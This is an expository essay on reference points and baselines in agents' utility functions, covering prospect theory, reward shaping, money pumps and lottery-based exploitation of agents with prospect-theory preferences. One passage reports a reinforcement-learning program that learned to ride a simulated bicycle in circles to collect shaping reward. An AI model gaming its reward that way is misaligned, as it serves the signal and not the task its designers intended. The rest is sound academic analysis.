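# Reference points and baselines in an agent's utility, and how they affect exploitability

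## Absolute and relative utility, and when the difference matters

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent (a person, firm or machine) might reach, and the agent chooses whatever brings it the highest number. If the number depends only on the outcome, the agent has an *absolute* utility. If it also depends on what the agent compares the outcome with (what it had before, what would have happened without the agent, what it expected), the utility is *reference-dependent*, and the point of comparison is the *reference point*. A reference point that a designer writes into an objective, usually as some state of the world, is commonly called a *baseline*.

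A shopkeeper who wants as much money as possible in the till has an absolute utility, while one who wants today's takings to beat yesterday's has a reference-dependent utility. On most days the two would run the shop in the same way. Many baselines don't change what an agent does, but others change it a good deal, and some of those give outsiders a new way to make money from the agent.

### Lotteries and expected utility

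Options rarely lead to one sure outcome. A *lottery* lists the possible outcomes x₁, x₂, … with their probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and expected utility theory scores it by the weighted average

U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Expected utility theory rests on four conditions, which *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) traces to work by Savage and Samuelson in the early 1950s. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers (independence). An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximises the expected value of some function u. The conditions determine u only up to a positive affine transformation,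 which means that multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant changes none of the agent's choices. Whether a baseline matters therefore often depends on whether it only adds a constant to u.

The shape of u determines the agent's attitude to risk. If u is concave, so that each additional unit adds less utility than the one before, the agent prefers a sure 100 to a coin flip between 0 and 200. If u is a straight line, the agent cares only about the average payoff.

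This leaves open what the x's are, but they are usually taken to be final wealth, or more generally the whole state in which the agent ends up. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) calls this assumption asset integration: an agent with wealth w accepts a gamble if the utility of w combined with the gamble exceeds the utility of w alone. Absolute utility applies this assumption, so the agent adds everything up first and then values the total.

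### Gains and losses from a reference point

People often fail to add what they have already received to the outcomes they are choosing between. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. In the first, you receive 1,000 and then choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In the second, you receive 2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In total, both problems offer the same choice between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure amount in the first problem and the gamble in the second. They seem to have treated the initial payment as the new zero and judged only the gains and losses that followed.

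A reference-dependent utility replaces u(x) with v(x − r), where r is the reference point. Outcomes above r are gains and those below it are losses. The economist Harry Markowitz suggested something close to this in 1952, with present wealth as r.

The reference point r could be the status quo, a counterfactual, or the agent's expectation. The *status quo*, meaning what the agent has now, is the traditional choice. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the agent or somebody else had acted differently. Impact penalties, which discourage a machine from changing the world, often use one, and so do bargaining theorists when they ask what each side gets if talks fail. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) argue for the agent's *expectation*, using the example of an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000. That salary is a large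 gain relative to the status quo, but hardly anyone would feel it as one. They add that most experiments cited as evidence for the status quo cannot distinguish it from expectation, because the subjects presumably expected to keep what they had.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger list further candidates for the reference point r (past experience, aspirations, salient round numbers) and warn that an analyst who can choose r after the fact can fit a great many behaviours. Somebody judging an agent therefore learns little from hearing that it is loss-averse unless they also know what it counts as a loss.

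### The value function of prospect theory

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, gives v a particular shape. It is zero at the reference point. It shows *diminishing sensitivity*: each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. And it shows *loss aversion*: a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The version in general use comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Writing z for x − r, it is

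v(z) = z^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(−z)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β set how quickly sensitivity to gains and losses diminishes as they grow, and λ is the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With those values, a gain of 100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of 100 has a value of about −129. This is consistent with the raw choices, in which the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. Twenty-five students paid a flat fee are limited evidence, and how well the estimates apply to other people, or to machines, is an empirical question.

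The exponent explains the pair of problems above. With r at 1,000, the sure 500 has a value of 237 and the coin flip 218, so the agent prefers the sure 500. With r at 2,000, every outcome is a loss, so both values are multiplied by −2.25 and the agent prefers the coin flip. Loss aversion doesn't affect either preference, because neither problem mixes gains and losses.

The theory's second component is *probability weighting*. People treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Tversky and Kahneman fitted a one-parameter curve to this, with a median parameter of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. On the curve for gains, a 1% chance counts like about 5.5%, and a 99% chance like about 91%. Their median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payout, and a 99% chance at $188. Combined with diminishing sensitivity, probability weighting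 produces a fourfold pattern, which 22 of the 25 students showed. They took risks when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided risks when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. The 1992 version applies the curve to cumulative probabilities (the chance of doing at least this well) rather than to each outcome's own probability, so the theory doesn't predict that people knowingly pick a lottery that is worse in every respect.

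Weighting and reference dependence are separate departures from expected utility. An agent can have either without the other.

### An agent with 1,000 units

A simple example makes the differences easier to see. An agent holds 1,000 units of something it always wants more of. The absolute version of the agent values x units at x. The status-quo version compares x with a reference point r, which starts at 1,000. It counts each unit gained once and each unit lost twice (λ = 2), so its value function is linear on each side of r, and it does not distort probabilities. The reference point can then either stay at 1,000 or follow the agent's holdings, and this choice is important.

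| Offer to the agent at 1,000 units | Absolute version | Status-quo version (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A sure gain of 50 | +50, accepts | +50, accepts |
| Coin flip: win 150 or lose 100 | +25, accepts | −25, refuses |
| Coin flip: win 200 or lose 100 | +50, accepts | 0, indifferent |
| Forced choice: lose 60 for sure, or flip a coin to lose 100 or nothing | −60 against −50, flips | −120 against −100, flips |

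The two versions behave differently only when an offer includes both a gain and a loss. When an offer includes only gains or only losses, the status-quo version has linear utility, like the other version.

### What it means to exploit an agent

*Exploitability* is the extent to which another party can profit by changing an agent's options, beliefs or reference point in a way that leaves the agent worse off by some stated measure. The simplest method is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less and nothing in return, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable at the time. Another party can also make a *threat*, which is an announcement that the target will end up worse off than the *default* unless it complies. The default is what would have happened if nobody had announced anything. A *bribe* is an announcement that the target will end up better off than the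 default if it complies.

The remaining way to exploit an agent is to move its reference point, which works only on agents that have one. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a car dealers' tactic called throwing a lowball. The dealer promises a very low price, waits until the customer has come to think of the car as theirs, then raises the price. Walking away now feels like losing a car, so the customer may pay a price they would have refused on arrival. Kőszegi and Rabin note that the tactic can fail if the new price looks too bad compared with the promised one.

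All of these definitions depend on the words "worse off", which are ambiguous for an agent whose reference point can change. Suppose a swindler persuades the status-quo version of the agent to regard 700 units as its normal holding, and also takes 100 of its 1,000 units. The agent now holds 900 and scores itself at +200, so by its new reference point it is better off, even though it has lost 100 units. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, in their model, lowering a person's reference point while holding the outcome fixed makes that person happier.

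One could still measure the agent's welfare from its moving reference point, on the view that a gain is real if the agent registers it as one. O'Donoghue and Sprenger say that, for people, it seems natural to count gain-loss utility if it reflects true pleasure and pain. But they also give a reason to doubt this, because fairly innocuous changes in an experiment's procedure can get people to recode gains as losses. A welfare measure that others can shift by rewording a question gives the agent poor protection against exploitation.

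In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, whether a shop harms a shopper can depend on whether her utility includes gains and losses relative to her expectations. She values a pair of shoes at 1 and faces a price of either zero or one-half, each equally likely. She knows she will buy the shoes if they are free, so she comes to expect them, and that expectation makes her buy at one-half too. Her consumption utility is 0.75, since she gets something worth 1 for an average of 0.25. Her full utility also includes the loss she feels when she pays one-half but might have paid nothing. If gains and losses carry the same basic weight as consumption, her full utility is 0.75 − 0.125(λ − 1), where λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. This is about 0.59 at λ = 2.25, but it falls below zero when λ exceeds 7, and she would then have been better off if the shop had been closed.

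Any fixed reference point gives the 1,000-unit agent the same ranking of sure outcomes, with more units always better. Both versions would therefore accept the number of units as a measure of sure outcomes, as long as r doesn't change partway through. This measure is less neutral for lotteries, because two fixed reference points can rank them differently. With several goods, two fixed reference points can rank even sure outcomes differently.

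### When a baseline changes nothing

Suppose a designer takes an agent with utility u and, hoping to make it more modest, tells it to maximise its utility *minus* the utility of some baseline. Let a be the action it picks, X(a) the outcome, which may be random, and B the baseline, which may be random too. The agent's score is the expectation

S(a) = E[u(X(a)) − u(B)] = E[u(X(a))] − E[u(B)].

The second step uses only the fact that the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations. Now suppose the agent's choice has no effect on the distribution of B. Then E[u(B)] is the same number c for every action, and for any two actions a and a′

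S(a) − S(a′) = E[u(X(a))] − E[u(X(a′))].

The agent therefore chooses exactly as it would without the baseline. This holds even if the agent doesn't know B, or if B is correlated with the outcome, as when one storm affects both. If the agent learns something about B before it acts, c changes by the same amount for every option.

Suppose a coin toss sets the baseline at 0 or 2,000 units, and the absolute agent must choose between 1,100 units for sure and an even chance of 900 or 1,400. Without the baseline, the agent compares 1,100 with an expected 1,150. Subtracting the baseline lowers both figures by 1,000 on average, to 100 and 150, so the agent takes the gamble either way.

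O'Donoghue and Sprenger note the same thing for people who get ordinary utility from what they consume, plus a term with weight η for how it compares with the reference point r. If losses weigh no more than gains (λ = 1), total utility is (1 + η)u(x) − ηu(r). With r fixed, this is u(x) times a positive constant, plus another constant, so nobody could detect the reference point from behaviour. The baseline cancels when the agent subtracts *utilities*, u(x) − u(r), but the proof doesn't apply if the agent first subtracts *quantities* and then applies a curved function, v(x − r).

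Paying the agent step by step makes no difference either. Let it move through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and at each step reward it with the change in its utility. The total is

[u(s₁) − u(s₀)] + [u(s₂) − u(s₁)] + … + [u(s_T) − u(s_{T−1})] = u(s_T) − u(s₀).

If an agent earns a reward at each step equal to the improvement in its utility since the previous step, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to final utility minus initial utility. The agent cannot change its initial utility, so it maximizes the total by reaching the best final state it can.

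Machine-learning researchers know this cancellation from *reward shaping*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and designers often add small extra rewards to guide it. The program may then learn to collect the extras and neglect the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which reward is discounted for each step of delay. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other extra reward for transitions is guaranteed to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged.

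The discounted extra rewards form the same telescoping sum, which after T steps equals γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on for ever and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that shaping then adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state. If the task stops at a fixed time, the first term remains and depends on the final state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the program is then no longer maximising quite what its designer meant. This leftover term is unwanted in shaping, but it is the entire goal of an agent whose only reward is the change in its utility.

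In the second case, if the agent discounts later steps but the designer rewards the plain change, u(s′) − u(s), without the γ, the terms no longer cancel exactly. The discounted rewards add up to a weighted average of utility along the path, with more weight on early states, minus u(s₀). This makes the agent impatient, but it still has an absolute utility, now over whole histories, and the baseline, u(s₀), is still a constant.

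### When the baseline does matter

The invariance proof has two premises: that the agent subtracts one utility from another, weighting gains and losses equally, and that its choice does not change the baseline. If either premise fails, the baseline affects behaviour.

**Kinks and curves.** The status-quo version turns down an even chance to win 150 or lose 100 when r = 1,000. Move r to 900 and leave everything else as it was. Staying put now counts as a gain of 100. The coin flip leads to 1,150 or 900, a gain of 250 or of nothing, which averages 125. The agent accepts. The outcomes and the odds are the same and the choice has reversed, because the bend in v has moved out of the way. Curvature usually has the same effect, as the pair of problems with the opening gift shows. (Exponential utility is an exception: shifting a fixed r only multiplies its scores and adds a constant.)

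A kink also changes how an agent treats small risks. The status-quo version scores a coin flip for ±100 at −50 and would give up 25 units to avoid it. For a flip for ±1, it would give up a quarter of a unit. The amount it would give up falls in proportion to the stake, which economists call first-order risk aversion. With a smooth utility, that amount falls with the square of the stake and soon becomes negligible.

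A kink alone, however, does not stop an agent from being an expected-utility maximiser. If r is always 1,000, the status-quo version has the absolute utility u(x) = x above 1,000 and u(x) = 2x − 1,000 below it, and it satisfies all four conditions. Its behaviour stops fitting a single function of final holdings only when r differs from one choice to the next.

An observer can sometimes detect a reference point from an agent's choices. Take an agent that refuses even odds of winning $110 or losing $100. A sufficiently concave absolute utility would explain one such refusal, but, as the economist Matthew Rabin argued, it cannot sensibly explain the same refusal across a wide range of wealth. The online essay *Rabin's Paradox* calculates that the value of money would have to fall off so fast that an infinite prize would add at most 769 times the utility of the first dollar, while losing $1,000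 would lower utility by more than 2,000 times that amount. The agent would therefore have to refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $1,000. A loss-averse agent whose r follows its wealth can refuse the small bet at every level of wealth and still accept some larger ones. With λ = 2, it is always indifferent to even odds of winning 2 or losing 1, and of winning 2,000 or losing 1,000. Several commenters on the essay object that real people turn down the small bet because they suspect a scam, or because losing $100 would wreck the month's budget. These objections are fair, so one refused bet is weak evidence of a reference point, but the same refusal at many levels of wealth is much stronger evidence.

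Current axiomatic work starts from independence, the condition that fails when r moves. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) weakens independence but keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity. Mixing two lotteries with a third must preserve their order only if the mixtures share a reference point and no outcome crosses from gain to loss. A fifth axiom splits the outcomes at a reference point that the model derives by maximisation, so different lotteries can have different reference points. A sixth makes the penalty on losses shrink as the spread between outcomes grows. Charles-Cadogan presents the result as conditional on these restrictions, and the sixth axiom is a strong one. The model divides the loss term by its λ instead of multiplying by it, so a larger λ means a lighter penalty.

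Even a straight-line utility does not protect an agent from exploitation if its actions can change the baseline. The score is E[u(X(a))] − E[u(B(a))], so the agent can raise it by lowering the second term. Suppose the absolute agent has 1,000 units and is given a baseline of 1,000 to subtract. It scores 0 by doing nothing. If someone offers to bring the baseline down to 700 for 100 units, the agent accepts, because it then scores 900 − 700 = 200. It would give anyone up to 300 units for the same reduction, and would end up with fewer units each time. Managers have the same incentive when their bonus depends on beating a budget they helped write.

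The extreme case is an agent whose reference point is its own true expectation of what its choice will bring. With linear utility the score of any action is

E[X(a) − E[X(a)]] = E[X(a)] − E[X(a)] = 0.

If an agent measures gains and losses against the average outcome it correctly expects from its choice, every option scores zero, and the agent is indifferent between ruin and wealth. Adding loss aversion makes it prefer any certain outcome to any gamble. Gains and losses around the mean are equal in size on average, so doubling the weight on losses (λ = 2) gives every gamble a negative score and leaves every certain outcome at zero. For example, an even chance of 1,000 or 3,000 units scores −500, so the agent would choose to receive nothing for certain instead.

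Kőszegi and Rabin's model avoids this by adding the ordinary utility of consumption to the gain-loss part. They observe that, evaluated in advance, the gain-loss part is zero for a certain outcome and negative for an uncertain one. So when nothing is uncertain, a person who picks the best plan she can stick to does just what an absolute agent would do. Timing also matters, because their reference point is the expectation held in the *recent past*. If the agent formed that expectation before the choice came up, and nothing it does now can alter it, the expectation is again a fixed baseline and the invariance proof covers the linear case. An expectation that updates at the moment of choice can make the agent exploitable.

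**Baselines that reset.** If a status-quo baseline r resets to the agent's holdings after every step, the agent scores each change separately. With linear utility, these scores add up to the score for the overall change, so resetting makes no difference as long as the agent counts every step. With a kink at r, gains and losses of equal size don't cancel. For example, if losses count double, an agent that goes from 1,000 to 1,100 and back scores +100 and then −200. Its net score is −100 although its holdings are unchanged, so it will avoid round trips that the absolute version is indifferent to.

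Round trips become attractive when losses carry less weight than gains. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts the case of a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned reward for getting closer and lost none for moving away, which amounts to λ = 0, and it learned to ride in circles. The changes in potential around any closed loop sum to zero, so gains and losses cancel only when they carry equal weight, and a program that collects only the gains earns reward on every lap. By the bound in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), such a program in a grid navigation task could collect up to 0.118 per six-step circuit between two neighbouring cells, or about 2.0 in all if it shuttled forever with a discount factor of 0.99.

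Resets also make an agent's choices depend on when it last updated its reference point. Suppose the status-quo version has just lost 100 units and somebody offers an even chance to win 110 or lose 100. If r is still 1,000, the agent's utility is −200 and the gamble averages −195, so it accepts. If r has already dropped to 900, the gamble averages −45 against 0, so it refuses. Grouping bets together has a similar effect. O'Donoghue and Sprenger discuss a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused an even chance to win $200 or lose $100 but would have taken a hundred such bets. For any λ between 2 and 3, an agent refuses one of these bets but accepts two if it counts its gains and losses only after both. If it counts them after each bet, it refuses them all. An outsider who controls when the agent resets r or counts its gains and losses therefore has some control over which bets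 it accepts.

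## Testing the agent against trades and lotteries

Anyone who can make offers to an agent can find out where its utility is vulnerable, ideally starting with the simplest offers. Single swaps reveal loss aversion (the kink in the value function), sequences of swaps reveal diminishing sensitivity (its curvature), and lotteries with small probabilities reveal probability weighting. Loss aversion makes an agent turn down good trades, but only diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting makes it accept bad ones.

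### Single swaps

Suppose an agent owns a mug that is worth 10 to it, and a trader offers to swap it for a pen that is also worth 10. The agent's reference point is what it owns, and it counts losses double (λ = 2). Gaining the pen counts as +10 and losing the mug counts as −20, so the swap scores −10 and the agent refuses. If it had owned the pen, it would have refused the mug for the same reason.

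People behave somewhat like this. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001; journal version 2003) cites an experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave mugs to one group and chocolate bars to another. A few minutes later he offered everyone an exchange, and people strongly tended to keep whichever gift they had.

The agent can miss out on gains by refusing trades. It will not give up the mug for anything worth less than 20, so it turns down a pen worth 15 and misses a gain of 5. If two such agents each own something worth 10 to them and would value the other's at 15, neither will trade, and together they miss a gain of 10.

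However, no trader receives that difference or can use the refusals to build a money pump. The agent weighs losses more than gains, so its score for a swap is never higher than the plain change in value, which counts gains and losses equally. The agent therefore never accepts a swap that lowers the plain value of its holdings, and a chain of accepted swaps can't lower it either. This holds for any number of goods, even if the reference point resets after every swap.

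### Sequences of swaps

This argument fails when the value function is curved. Suppose an agent has the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, an exponent of 0.88 and λ = 2.25. It owns a few thousand units of each of 1,001 goods and values a unit of each equally. It scores the change in each good separately and adds up the scores. A trader asks for 1,020 units of the first good and offers one unit of each of the other 1,000. The gains score 1 each, for a total of 1,000, and the loss scores about −999, so the agent accepts. The trader then makes the same offer for each of the other goods in turn, and the agent accepts every time. By the end it has given up 1,020 units of every good and received 1,000, so it has 20 fewer units of each than it started with.

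The pump works because the agent is much less sensitive to the 1,020th unit it loses than to the first unit it gains. Loss aversion makes the pump harder to run. With exponent α and loss-aversion coefficient λ, the trader needs more than λ^(1/(1−α)) separate gains of equal size to overcome it. That is about 861 gains for the median values, but three would be enough if λ were 1.1 and α were unchanged.

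A trader can also spread the gains over time. If the agent resets its reference point after every payment and adds up the scores, it will pay 1,020 today to get back 1 a day for 1,000 days, and nearly 1,400 to get back the same 1,000 in 10,000 payments of 0.1. An agent that treated the first deal as a single change would score the net loss of 20 at about −31 and refuse.

Munro and Sugden give a smaller cycle, with two goods. Their consumer starts with 1 unit of the first good and 3 of the second, moves to 2 of each, and then to 3 and 1. Each swap scores +2, because gaining a unit of the first good adds 12 and losing a unit of the second subtracts 10. Returning directly to the start scores +3, because gaining two units of the second good adds 17 and losing two units of the first subtracts 14, hardly more than the 13 for losing one. The consumer would pay a small fee for each swap and could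 repeat the cycle indefinitely. Losses outweigh equal gains in this example too, but only by 6 to 11 per cent. Munro and Sugden say that they know of no evidence of people trading in such cycles, and that the curvature in losses does not help explain how people choose between goods.

Both pumps that use swaps depend on two assumptions. First, the agent's reference point must move to its new holdings after each swap. If it didn't move, the agent would rank all bundles by one fixed function, which cannot produce a cycle. Second, the agent must be short-sighted, taking each swap without considering how its reference point will change or what the trader will offer next. Munro and Sugden make both assumptions, and cite George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, who found some evidence that people fail to predict how owning something will change their preferences.

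An agent that looked ahead to the end of the series would see that it would end up 20 units short of everything, and would refuse the first offer. However, *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, argues that foresight blocks the standard money pump but that other versions work on agents who use it.

### Reference-dependent preferences without cycles

An agent can have a reference point and still be safe from such sequences. Munro and Sugden set out seven conditions, five of which apply to the agent's preferences as seen from any one reference point. Three of these five are completeness, transitivity and continuity over bundles of goods. The other two are that the agent prefers more to less, and that it prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.

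The sixth condition is that small changes in the reference point change the agent's preferences only slightly. The seventh rules out the pump directly. If a chain of swaps leads from x to y, and the agent is willing to make each swap given what it holds at the time, it must not strictly prefer x to y once it holds y. Munro and Sugden assume this condition rather than deriving it. They argue that people who trade in markets might learn to avoid preferences that others can exploit, and that reluctance to leave the status quo tends to prevent cycles anyway.

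They also give a family of utility functions that meets all seven conditions:

u(x, r) = A(r) [Σ γᵢ rᵢ^(ρ−β) xᵢ^β]^(1/β), with β ≤ ρ < 1.

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i, rᵢ is the reference amount, and γᵢ is the good's weight. The factor A(r) does not affect choices made from a given reference point. The underlying long-run utility, ν(x) = [Σ γᵢ xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ), does not depend on a reference point, and the agent never accepts a swap that lowers it. Take two equally weighted goods with ρ = 0.5 and β = −1. The bundles (4, 4) and (9, 1) both have a long-run utility of 4, but an agent holding either one refuses to swap it for the other.

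Long-run utility never falls in a swap this agent accepts, just as plain value never fell for the agent with the mug. A designer can check any reference-dependent agent by looking for a fixed scale that no acceptable swap lowers. If there is one, no sequence of swaps can leave the agent with less than it started with.

Under the seven conditions, an agent with a fixed set of trading opportunities also tends towards holdings that it would not trade away, provided it keeps taking a reasonable share of the available gains. An agent that values only changes in its holdings, and not the totals, may not settle. If it accepts a swap once, it will accept the same swap again after its reference point adjusts, and will continue until it runs out of the good it is giving up.

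Sometimes an observer cannot make offers and has only a record of what an agent bought. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) shows how to calculate how much money a middleman could have made from the agent. In the paper's example, a consumer buys 1 unit of one good and 2 of another when the prices are 1 and 2, then 2 units and 1 unit when the prices are 2 and 1. Each purchase costs 5. A middleman could have bought each bundle for 4 in the other period and sold it to the consumer for 5, making a total profit of 2.

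They prove that the largest such profit equals the smallest amount the consumer can have overspent, taken across all well-behaved utility functions that are summed over the periods. They also show that, in the long run, a middleman who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs earns as much per period as one who foresees everything. But the profit reflects any departure from this kind of utility, so a positive profit does not prove that the agent has a reference point.

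### Lotteries

Probability weighting makes an agent far more exploitable than either of the other components does. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) considers a firm that cares only about its average profit and sells gambles to consumers with these preferences. Under conditions that virtually every version of the theory in use satisfies, the firm can make its expected profit as large as it likes. For any gamble, there is another that makes both the firm and the consumer better off, so the standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium.

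Suppose a seller charges 100 for a one-in-a-million chance of 3.63 million, and the buyer has Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter values. To the buyer, losing 100 has a value of about −129. The prize has a value of about 592,000, and the buyer weights a one-in-a-million chance as if it were one in 4,570. The chance of winning is therefore worth just over 129, slightly more than enough to offset the price, so the buyer accepts. The seller pays out 3.63 on average and keeps more than 96. Because gains and losses have the same exponent, multiplying the price and the prize by 1,000 multiplies both of their values by the same factor, so the buyer will also pay 100,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of 3.63 billion.

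Switching parts of the theory off and on shows which ones cause this. The table gives the smallest prize for which an agent would pay 100 to have a one-in-a-million chance of winning it.

| Parts of the theory in use | Smallest prize | Seller's average payout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 100 |
| Loss aversion | 225 million | 225 |
| Loss aversion and curvature | about 1.65 billion | about 1,650 |
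| Weighting | about 457,000 | about 0.46 |
| Weighting and loss aversion | about 1.03 million | about 1.03 |
| All three | about 3.63 million | about 3.63 |

The seller makes money only when the buyer weights probabilities. Loss aversion and curvature both make the ticket harder to sell.

A prize of 1/p with probability p always costs the seller 1 on average, and the buyer's score for it is w⁺(p)v(1/p). In general, the trick works if this score grows without limit as p shrinks, because for any price there is then a prize the buyer will pay it for. With the median parameter values, the weight w⁺(p) falls roughly like p^0.61 while the value v(1/p) grows like p^−0.88, so the score grows roughly like p^−0.27.

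Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, attributes a matching condition for losses to Azevedo and Gottlieb: w⁻(p)v(−1/p) goes to zero as p does. An agent that meets it hardly minds a huge loss if the loss is rare enough, and will accept the risk of one in return for a modest benefit. Hinnosaar reports that virtually all the proposed models satisfy this condition, but Tversky and Kahneman's median values do not. Their exponents are 0.69 for probability weighting and 0.88 for value, so the score for the loss grows in size like p^−0.19 as p shrinks. An agent with these values is instead so averse to rare, huge losses that an insurer can exploit it. The agent would pay nearly 20 to insure against a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million, which costs the insurer 1 on average.

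An agent without a reference point can also be exploited if it distorts probabilities. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* (Liu, Miller and Psomas) studies a buyer who values money linearly and applies a single weighting curve to all outcomes, which makes the reference point irrelevant. Suppose the buyer treats a probability x as a larger probability w. The seller offers to pay a with probability x and otherwise to collect aw/(1 − w). The buyer values this offer at zero, while the seller earns a(w − x)/(1 − w) on average. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, a 10% chance is treated as about 18.6%. Such a buyer would accept a 10% chance of winning 1,000 against a 90% chance of paying 228, and the seller would make about 105 on average.

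### Gamblers who never stop

An agent that weights probabilities can ruin itself without anyone designing a special lottery for it. Ebert and Strack proved in *Until the Bitter End* (2015) that a naive agent with prospect-theory preferences never stops gambling if it has enough different gambling strategies to choose from. The agent is *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that its preferences about a later choice change by the time it makes that choice. It is naive because it does not expect this change.

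A gambler has linear value on each side of the reference point, λ = 2.25, and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves. A casino offers fair coin flips for 1 unit. A single flip scores about −0.6, so the gambler would refuse it. But they can also plan to keep flipping until they are either 1 unit down or 19 units up. They have a 5% chance of reaching 19 first. The weighting curves raise the weight on that chance to 13% and lower the weight on the 95% chance of losing 1 to 85%, so the plan scores about +0.6 and the gambler starts playing. Half the time they lose the first flip and should leave under the plan. But a new plan of the same kind, starting from the new position, now looks just as attractive, so they stay.

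Ebert and Strack prove this for any reference point, even when the odds are against the gambler. A gambler who loses money on average and cannot borrow is certain to go bankrupt. An investor with the same preferences never exercises an option, such as the right to start a project at a set cost, even when doing so immediately would be profitable. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser immediately leaves any fair or unfavourable game. Even most risk-loving ones leave if the game is unfavourable enough and its swings are small.

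The theorem requires weighting to be strong compared with loss aversion. For at least one probability p, the agent must have

w⁺(p) > λp/(1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p)/(1 − p + λp).

With Tversky and Kahneman's curves and λ = 2.25, winning probabilities of up to 7.2% meet this condition, so ordinary gambles can qualify. The gambles must also be available at every point. In a model by the economist Nicholas Barberis, the casino offers at most five even-money bets, and towards the end there is no time left to build a plan with a small chance of a large win, so a naive gambler can stop. If each bet is instead on a single number in French roulette, with a 1 in 37 chance of winning, the gambler plays to the end however long the casino stays open. The result may not hold for expensive bets at nearly even odds, such as high-stakes blackjack.

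Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017), in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, replied that the result depends on the gambler using only fixed plans. A gambler who can also leave the decision to chance, for instance by tossing a coin, may stop voluntarily. The theorem also does not cover a gambler who can commit to the original plan. Ebert and Strack allow that pure prospect theory may be a straw man, since it gives strange results for small probabilities even in a single choice. This is a good reason to doubt that the theory fully describes people, but it does not make an agent that really does maximise this function any less exploitable.

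### Bounded utility and limits on stakes

An upper bound on utility limits how much the agent can lose on a lottery ticket. Suppose no prize can have more utility than a gain of 10,000. The agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median values will then pay at most about 0.28 for a one-in-a-million ticket. A seller who offers a prize of 10,000 pays out 0.01 per ticket on average, so the seller still profits, but the profit on each ticket is now limited.

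A lower bound has the opposite effect. Hinnosaar proves that, when buyers do not weight probabilities, a seller can extract unlimited expected payments if and only if the buyers' disutility per unit lost shrinks to zero as losses grow. Any utility with a floor meets this condition, including an absolute utility. In Hinnosaar's auction, the winner usually gets the object for nothing but occasionally owes a huge sum that depends on the second-highest bid. Once that sum is close to the floor, raising it barely deters buyers, so the seller's revenue depends mostly on the buyers' budgets and much less on how they value the object. Rásonyi and Rodrigues (2013), in *Continuous-Time Portfolio Optimisation for a Behavioural Investor with Bounded Utility on Gains*, find a related problem for an investor who does weight probabilities. Bounding the utility of gains keeps the value the investor can achieve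 finite, but a best strategy can exist only if the weight on rare losses does not vanish too quickly as they become rarer.

An agent with curvature but no weighting is still open to the same kind of trade. With the median exponent and λ, it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing 262 million for a sure 100. If it could cover the loss, the other party would make about 162 on average. Without weighting, an agent whose utility is straight on either side of a kink is safe from such trades. As with swaps, when its reference point is fixed at its current holdings, it scores any gamble no higher than the gamble's average payoff, so it never accepts one that loses money on average.

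The remaining defence is to limit the stakes. Hinnosaar notes that capping payments is enough, but that a regulator who does not know what buyers are willing to pay may set the cap too low and block worthwhile sales. The cap also has to apply to total losses, because a cap on each bet does not limit the number of bets. Liu and colleagues describe a seller who offers one tiny lottery after another until the buyer has lost more than the amount of an opening bid, and then hands over the object for free. With enough rounds, the seller collects everything the object was worth to the buyer.

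Another option is to restrict the form of the sale. Liu and colleagues show that if the price is fixed and only the goods the buyer receives are random, the seller makes no more from a buyer who weights probabilities than from one who does not. The proof requires each possible set of goods to contain the next smaller one. The prizes are also limited to goods the seller has for sale, so the seller cannot offer a huge cash jackpot.

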